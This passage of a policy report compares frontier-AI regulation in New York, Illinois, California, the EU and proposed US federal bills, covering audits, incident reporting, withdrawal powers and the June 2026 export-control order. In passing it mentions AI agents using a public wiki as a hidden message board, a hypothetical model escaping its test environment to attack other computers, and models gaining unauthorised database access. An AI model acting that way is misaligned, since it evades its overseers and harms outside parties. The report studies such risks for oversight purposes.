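| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

New York's main addition is an office that can write regulations. Under the amended RAISE Act, this office can require developers to report or publish more information, for instance by sending the office their frameworks or giving more details after an incident. It could therefore fill some of the gaps left by California's law without waiting for the legislature. It can also share summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. But the clause on new requirements deals with information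 and would be hard to interpret as permission to ban a model.

The rule against operating without a filed disclosure statement looks more like a ban. Besides the company details, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so an ambitious regulator might try to demand information about risk. Even then, the developer would have to file the information but would not need a good test result. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. A company just large enough to count as a large developer takes in almost $1.4 million a day, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter any large developer.

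Illinois adopted the same rule about disclosure statements. Its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

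### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

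The auditor can read the unredacted documents, which are not public. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements, describes any material deviation, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted report to the state agency and the attorney general.

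This audit checks the developer's compliance, not the model's safety. If the developer's framework allows release when testers defeat the filter in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, the auditor checks that the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and applied its rule. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether one in a hundred is far too high for a model that can help make a biological weapon. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model, or fail it with a harmless one, for example by forgetting its yearly review of the framework.

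An outside evaluator who tests the model itself comes closer to judging its safety. All three states require developers to disclose how much such evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but none requires developers to use them.

The Illinois act's audit still fixes a weakness in SB 53, under which outsiders would find it hard to discover that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. An unfavorable audit does not block a release, but it can give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The legislature evidently considered audits important, because a developer may follow a federal law instead of the Illinois act only if the federal law requires comparable audits.

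### The case for collecting evidence first

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended policies based on "trust but verify".

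The group argued that developers know much more than legislators about what their models can do. It compared this with the tobacco industry, whose companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. In passages that the Assembly committee quotes, the group argued that disclosure would let policymakers use the developers' knowledge "without stifling innovation". It also wanted developers to explain how they justify their safety decisions, so that outsiders could examine the reasoning as well as the result.

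*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a rule written too early may lock in methods that do not work, but a legislature that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. A reporting duty is supposed to ease this problem. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, public authorities check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues consider SB 53 a "critical first step" but insufficient, and they want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, also contributed to this report, so it is not an outside review of his group's advice.

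Anthropic supported SB 53 for a more commercial reason. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, it argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less. A common legal duty would protect companies that already published frameworks and system cards from rivals that chose not to.

### The objection that publication stops nothing

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". The criticism is fair, because the California experts had emphasised independent evaluation and, according to the committee's analysis, the audits removed from the bill were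 in line with their advice. Illinois has restored part of the verification, but California so far relies mostly on trusting developers.

Better verification would not answer the more basic objection that even an accurate report does not prevent a release. Publication can discourage a release by alarming customers or embarrassing managers, but a company that expects large profits may accept the embarrassment. A terrorist could also use the model before legislators have read the report and passed a stricter law.

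The argument for gathering evidence first is strongest against laws that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, which could soon be out of date. It is weaker against a general ban on unreasonable risk, because the required precautions could change as knowledge improved. A legislature can also require evidence and impose a ban in the same law. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both required developers to test their models and keep records, and both forbade the most dangerous releases. The evidence has also changed since 2024. Singer, Bateman and colleagues themselves report that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

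SB 53 does little to turn evidence into stricter rules. The yearly reports from the Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services cover the law's scope and past incidents, but neither agency has to consider whether reporting is still enough. New York and Illinois require their agencies to include any recommended changes to the law in their yearly reports, first due in January 2028 and January 2029.

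## The European Union's duty to assess, reduce and accept risk

Under the American reporting duties, a developer can disclose a grave risk and release the model anyway. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that finds a serious risk must also reduce it, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to have a model removed from the European market. The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code under which they set that limit themselves and promise not to release a model that exceeds it.

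### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as risk that is specific to very capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

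The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission is reviewing that figure. The experts who drafted the voluntary code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

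RGPD's *Article 55* requires a developer, which the Act calls a provider, to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. The developer must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack.

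The word "mitigate" is the main difference from SB 53. In California, the developer in the earlier example could publish its worrying biological result and do nothing more, unless its own framework required it. In the EU, doing nothing would violate Article 55. But the article doesn't specify how far the risk has to fall. If a developer reduced the risk somewhat by adding a filter, the Commission would have to decide whether that was enough.

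### What the Commission can do

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Between those dates, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Those rules cover uses of AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment. Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

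The AI Office, part of the Commission, is the supervisor. It can demand documents, information and access to a model to test it. Independent experts may test the model on its behalf, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

The strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" (European Commission, *Article 93*, including amendments up to 27 July 2026). The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Broadly, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. A recall would achieve little if the developer had let people download the model.

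The article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", so read literally, it lets the Commission have a model withdrawn without first evaluating it. A court would probably still expect good evidence for such a drastic step. Unlike the US Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission does not have to show that a catastrophe is imminent.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

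The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its requests, intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, far above the $1 million in SB 53. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the Commission's decisions, including the size of a fine.

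### The Code of Practice step by step

Article 55 is short and can leave a developer unsure what a proper assessment involves. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice and published the final version in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the process a signatory follows from its first risk assessment to the decision to release.

The developer writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

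**Identifying risks.** Every signatory has to consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm.

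**Analysing risks.** The developer gathers evidence from sources such as research papers, experts and past incidents, and then tests the model. The chapter gives "human uplift studies", like the trial with volunteers, as an example of a suitable test. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must normally involve independent outside evaluators, or justify to the AI Office why it has not. None of the three American states requires this much.

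**Comparing risks with acceptance criteria.** For each of the four listed risks, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. In the biological example, a model might reach the first tier if it helped novices find published information faster, and the second if it guided them past the steps where they usually fail. The developer states which safeguards each tier requires. It also adds a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model's abilities or users may find a way around the filter.

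Under the Code, the developer chooses the tiers and must explain how those tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. This is somewhat circular, since the developer also decides what "acceptable" means. The Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", and the AI Office can object that one is not. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and lists deciding which risks to accept as an unsolved problem. Marta Ziosi was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code.

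Measure 4.2 of the chapter is the closest European equivalent to the bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are not acceptable, or soon may not be, the developer must take appropriate measures before proceeding. These include, "as necessary", keeping the model off the market, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The developer must then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

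Suppose the model in the example reaches the second tier, where the framework allows release only if testers defeat the safeguards in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Testers defeat the filter more often than that, so the developer may not release the model until it has improved the filter and repeated the assessment. If the limit were one in a hundred, the developer could release the model, provided it could justify that limit to the AI Office.

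The developer must send the AI Office a model report by the day of release. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state what would make that justification fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's input and output from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends its reasons for proceeding.

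The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators learn far more from the European documents than from the Californian ones, but outside scientists may learn more from the Californian ones because California prioritizes publication.

After release, signatories must report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that their model was involved. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. If a model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's computers, a signatory would usually have five days to report it, while California would often not require a report.

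### What is law and what is voluntary

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory that follows every step can still face a fine if the Commission concludes that it violated Article 55.

| | AI Act, binding on every developer of such a model | Code of Practice, for signatories |
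|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Detailed methods, normally with outside evaluators |
| Reducing risk | A duty to mitigate, with no stated level | Until the risk meets the developer's own criteria |
| Release | No express ban | No release while the risk is unacceptable |
| Reports to the AI Office | Notice of the model, serious incidents, and information on request | Also the full framework and a report on each model |
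| Incident deadline | Without undue delay | Usually 2 to 15 days |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta still has the duties in Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it releases in the EU. Article 55 requires companies outside the Code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Such a company could write its own procedure without a rule like Measure 4.2, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the procedure reduced the risk enough. This would probably be harder than following the Code, because officials would have no agreed text to compare the procedure with.

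### A ban, a reporting duty or both

By itself, the Act combines a reporting duty, a duty to reduce risk and a power to remove models. It contains no sentence like SB 1047's ban on release. It does not require approval either, because the AI Office need not read or agree with the model report before release. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* reports that when a journalist asked about slowing down AI development, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that companies must prove their services safe, but left it to them whether to stop developing unsafe models.

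For signatories, the Code adds a ban on releasing models whose risk exceeds a limit that each developer chooses. SB 53 similarly requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. However, the Code requires signatories to promise to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable, while SB 53 leaves that promise optional. California can also fine a developer for breaking its framework, whereas breaking the Code is not grounds for a fine under the AI Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had violated the Act itself, which should not be difficult if the developer had released a model whose risk it had judged unacceptable.

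A developer could set lenient criteria, meet them and release a dangerous model. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to find the risk unreasonable even if the developer's own framework allowed it. In the EU, the Commission can reject the developer's criteria, evaluate the model and have it withdrawn. The EU can therefore get much the same result as a release ban, but only if officials act, and usually after the model is on the market.

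### Enforcement in 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that officials had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a new model. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing newer models from both companies, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It is unclear whether the new powers led to this.

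Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes one set about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission has not named the recipients.

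An incident involving OpenAI may become the first test of the reporting deadlines. On 5 September the company confirmed that its AI agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks, but Regnier would not say when the incident report had arrived. If the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had promised under the Code to report it within five days.

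Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Regnier said that in extreme cases the European Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission does not appear to have used that power since, or to have fined a developer under these rules. Before August, it had said it would rely first on technical discussions with developers and might use its formal powers if those were not enough.

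The AI Office may also have too few people to challenge many risk assessments. The Code's drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

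## Government powers to approve or stop a model

The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market. Congress has never given a US agency a power designed to do this, although the Commerce Department used export-control law to achieve much the same result in June 2026. Most of the recent federal proposals would let an official or a judge stop a particular model in an emergency. One older bill would involve the government before a model is released.

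### Government testing before release

The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Anyone who built a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, however small the company. On request, the developer would have to give the department:

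- the model's underlying code;
- its training data;
- its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run a copy;
- the software that runs it;
- detailed information about its training and design.

SB 53, by comparison, mainly requires summaries. With the weights, the department could test the model without its filters instead of relying on the developer's account. But spies and criminals would strongly want to steal the weights, and the bill that would give the department access to them has no specific rules for protecting them.

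Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would force developers to submit their models for testing before marketing them. That is broadly right, but a developer would not have to pass. Section 4 bars a company from deploying a model if the company has not taken part in the program or has withheld what the department asked for, but it does not mention the test results.

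Suppose the department's testers get past the filter in the earlier example and confirm that the model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risk, but the developer could still release the model unchanged.

The bill is also unclear about timing, because it does not define "participate". If participating requires the tests to be finished, a slow test could delay a release for months. If it only requires handing over the files, a developer could release the model before anyone has tested it.

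The bill therefore makes release depend on cooperation but does not impose a full approval requirement. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The law firm King & Spalding describes another federal bill that would require developers to register a frontier model before putting it on the market and to give the National Security Agency access for testing. A developer that refused access would be fined for each day the model remained available without the guidance that the tests produce.

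Federal testing is voluntary for now. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI describes a White House executive order that called for a voluntary program, led by the same agency, to evaluate models' offensive cyber abilities before release. Bullock adds that senior officials had even discussed mandatory licensing like that for new drugs.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

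Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers development and internal use as well as release. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's.

An order would normally go through four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
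2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

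If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the government has only five days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

An order can shut down the whole model or restrict only particular users, purposes or means of access. It can also apply only while certain safeguards are missing. In the biological example, the Secretary could order the developer to block laboratory questions until it had repaired the filter, while the rest of the service kept running. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe that repair. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed.

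At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The department therefore judges its own order, which makes this burden easier to meet.

Courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer may never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was justified.

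A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that usually favours the government. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue over it. However, an official who cited a national security threat short of an imminent catastrophe could argue that section 8 did not apply.

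### How licensed verifiers would raise the alarm

The Secretary cannot act on a danger that nobody has reported, so the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.

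The verifier's job is broader than that of the auditor in Illinois, who checks whether a company followed its own framework. A verifier assesses whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, weighing the model's benefits against its risks. It can see unredacted records and must also consider internal use. It reports to the developer and the government at least every six months, and sends an extra report within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

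If the verifier determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

Suppose a verifier learns that a new method defeats the biological filter nearly every time, and that people are sharing it on a forum where others are discussing an attack. The verifier would have to make a referral within three days. If it found the same weak filter but no sign that anyone planned to exploit the weakness, it might judge the safeguards inadequate but the risk not imminent. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations.

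The bill does not clearly make it a violation to reject those recommendations. It requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so whether developers must follow the recommendations would depend largely on those rules. Bullock found a similar weakness in an earlier draft, under which a developer could hire a verifier, grant it access and then do little about its advice.

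Bullock also warns about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and expects those under the Illinois law to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act's licences are meant to counter that pressure, because a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that a developer with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion without ever needing a verifier.

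Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first one able to take a client. The emergency power has no such delay, so for at least the first year the Secretary would have to rely on sources other than verifiers, such as incident reports and intelligence agencies.

### Proposals that give the power to someone else

Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only a judge could stop a model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report of 16 October 2026. The Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach the same casualty or damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack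 or a model evading its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This is similar to the FRONTIER Act, though evaluators would only have to register. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted the government to be able to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, and that it listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth kind of danger.

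Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have discussed a bill that comes closer to a release ban. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that developers might have to prove on request that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The Commerce Secretary could send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release.

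The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down and to report certain incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

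California may create its own shutdown power, as Newsom's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends. Legislators would still have to decide what evidence a shutdown order needs, how long it lasts and how quickly a court can review it. The exclusivity rule in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act covers only federal officials, so it would not by itself prevent California from using such a power.

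None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would trigger the power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody on the basis of a test result | Release is unlawful only if the developer has not taken part | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
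| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A reported incident | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of a listed kind | Anthropic is promoting it to lawmakers |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Undecided, with a possible role for federal courts | Undecided | No published text |
| California's recommendation | The state government | A dangerous model | Awaiting legislation |

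Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the other Senate negotiations had stalled. Newsquawk (2026), citing the newsletter Punchbowl, reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. They do not appear to have introduced it since. Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but no new bill text has followed.

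Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

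### The export-control order of June 2026

The Trump administration has stopped a model without any of these laws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Its sister model, Mythos 5, had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organisations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The reported concern was that users could make the model find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

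On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only those people at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter relied on two parts of export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

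Both arguments had weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner can count as an export, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The department had also issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that companies took to mean remote access to software was not an export.

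The government could have replied that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of this kind, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Mayer Brown is less critical on the facts and thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

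In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

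Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government published too little for outsiders to check the company's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that officials had not disclosed the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026), both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the order.

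On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 would return the next day, 19 days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear what had changed the officials' minds.

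No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Meanwhile, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received the preliminary reasons with the order, and Congress a copy within three days. The Secretary would also have had to determine that the weakness created an imminent risk of catastrophe, which would have been hard if Anthropic's description was accurate. But a 45-day provisional order would have covered the whole suspension. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, but it probably could not have put the evidence before a judge.

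Anthropic's point about other models might not have helped it much. The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but not if the source is another foundation model. The company could still have argued that help from a rival's product was "publicly available", a term that matters elsewhere in the definition.

### Who should make the first decision

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the FRONTIER Act lets developers decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. He says they would weigh the risks and benefits themselves, despite having a strong incentive to release. He credits the bill with letting the government halt a release afterward.

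The objection is sound, because section 8 does not apply if a verifier concludes that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but that no catastrophe is imminent. The developer can then release the model unless its own framework or a later regulation prevents it. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered that case because they banned unreasonable risks, imminent or not.

In September, a coalition that includes ARI, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. Binding standards could prohibit a release well before an emergency, but the government would need enough experts to write and update them.

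King prefers to leave the technical judgments to licensed verifiers. He argues that today's safety standards could soon be out of date and that verifiers can change their methods without a new law. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of the statute, but not a reason to let a developer release a model after its verifier has found the safeguards inadequate.

Bullock is more concerned about the government's lack of clear authority. He leaves open whether the June order was wise, but thinks officials had to improvise with laws written for other purposes and gave the company no due process. He expects security agencies to handle the next dangerous model the same way if Congress does nothing. He was writing about the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and he opposed that draft because it would have overridden too many state laws. According to King, Bullock later called the FRONTIER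 Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

Anthropic has reason to fear political misuse of these powers. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary, the court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for insisting on limits to military and surveillance uses of its models. The case did not concern the June order, which no court has found to be politically motivated.

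The FRONTIER Act would make such misuse harder to hide, since the Secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress. The Act is weakest in the first 45 days. The Secretary could issue an order even if the Under Secretary for AI Security disagreed, and a claim that a particular order was retaliation does not clearly fit the exception for constitutional challenges. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by requiring a judge's decision first, but the model would remain available while the judge considered the evidence. Congress could instead let an order take effect at once and have a judge review it within a few days, which neither text does.

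Developers also worry about delay. The Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the earlier House draft. This objection is stronger against compulsory testing, which could slow every frontier release, than against an emergency power that officials would rarely use. But even a rare order can do considerable damage, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

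### Acting before release or after the weights are public

Because section 8 also covers development and internal use, the Secretary could stop a model before its first release. But the Secretary would have difficulty showing that the danger is imminent when no customer has used the model.

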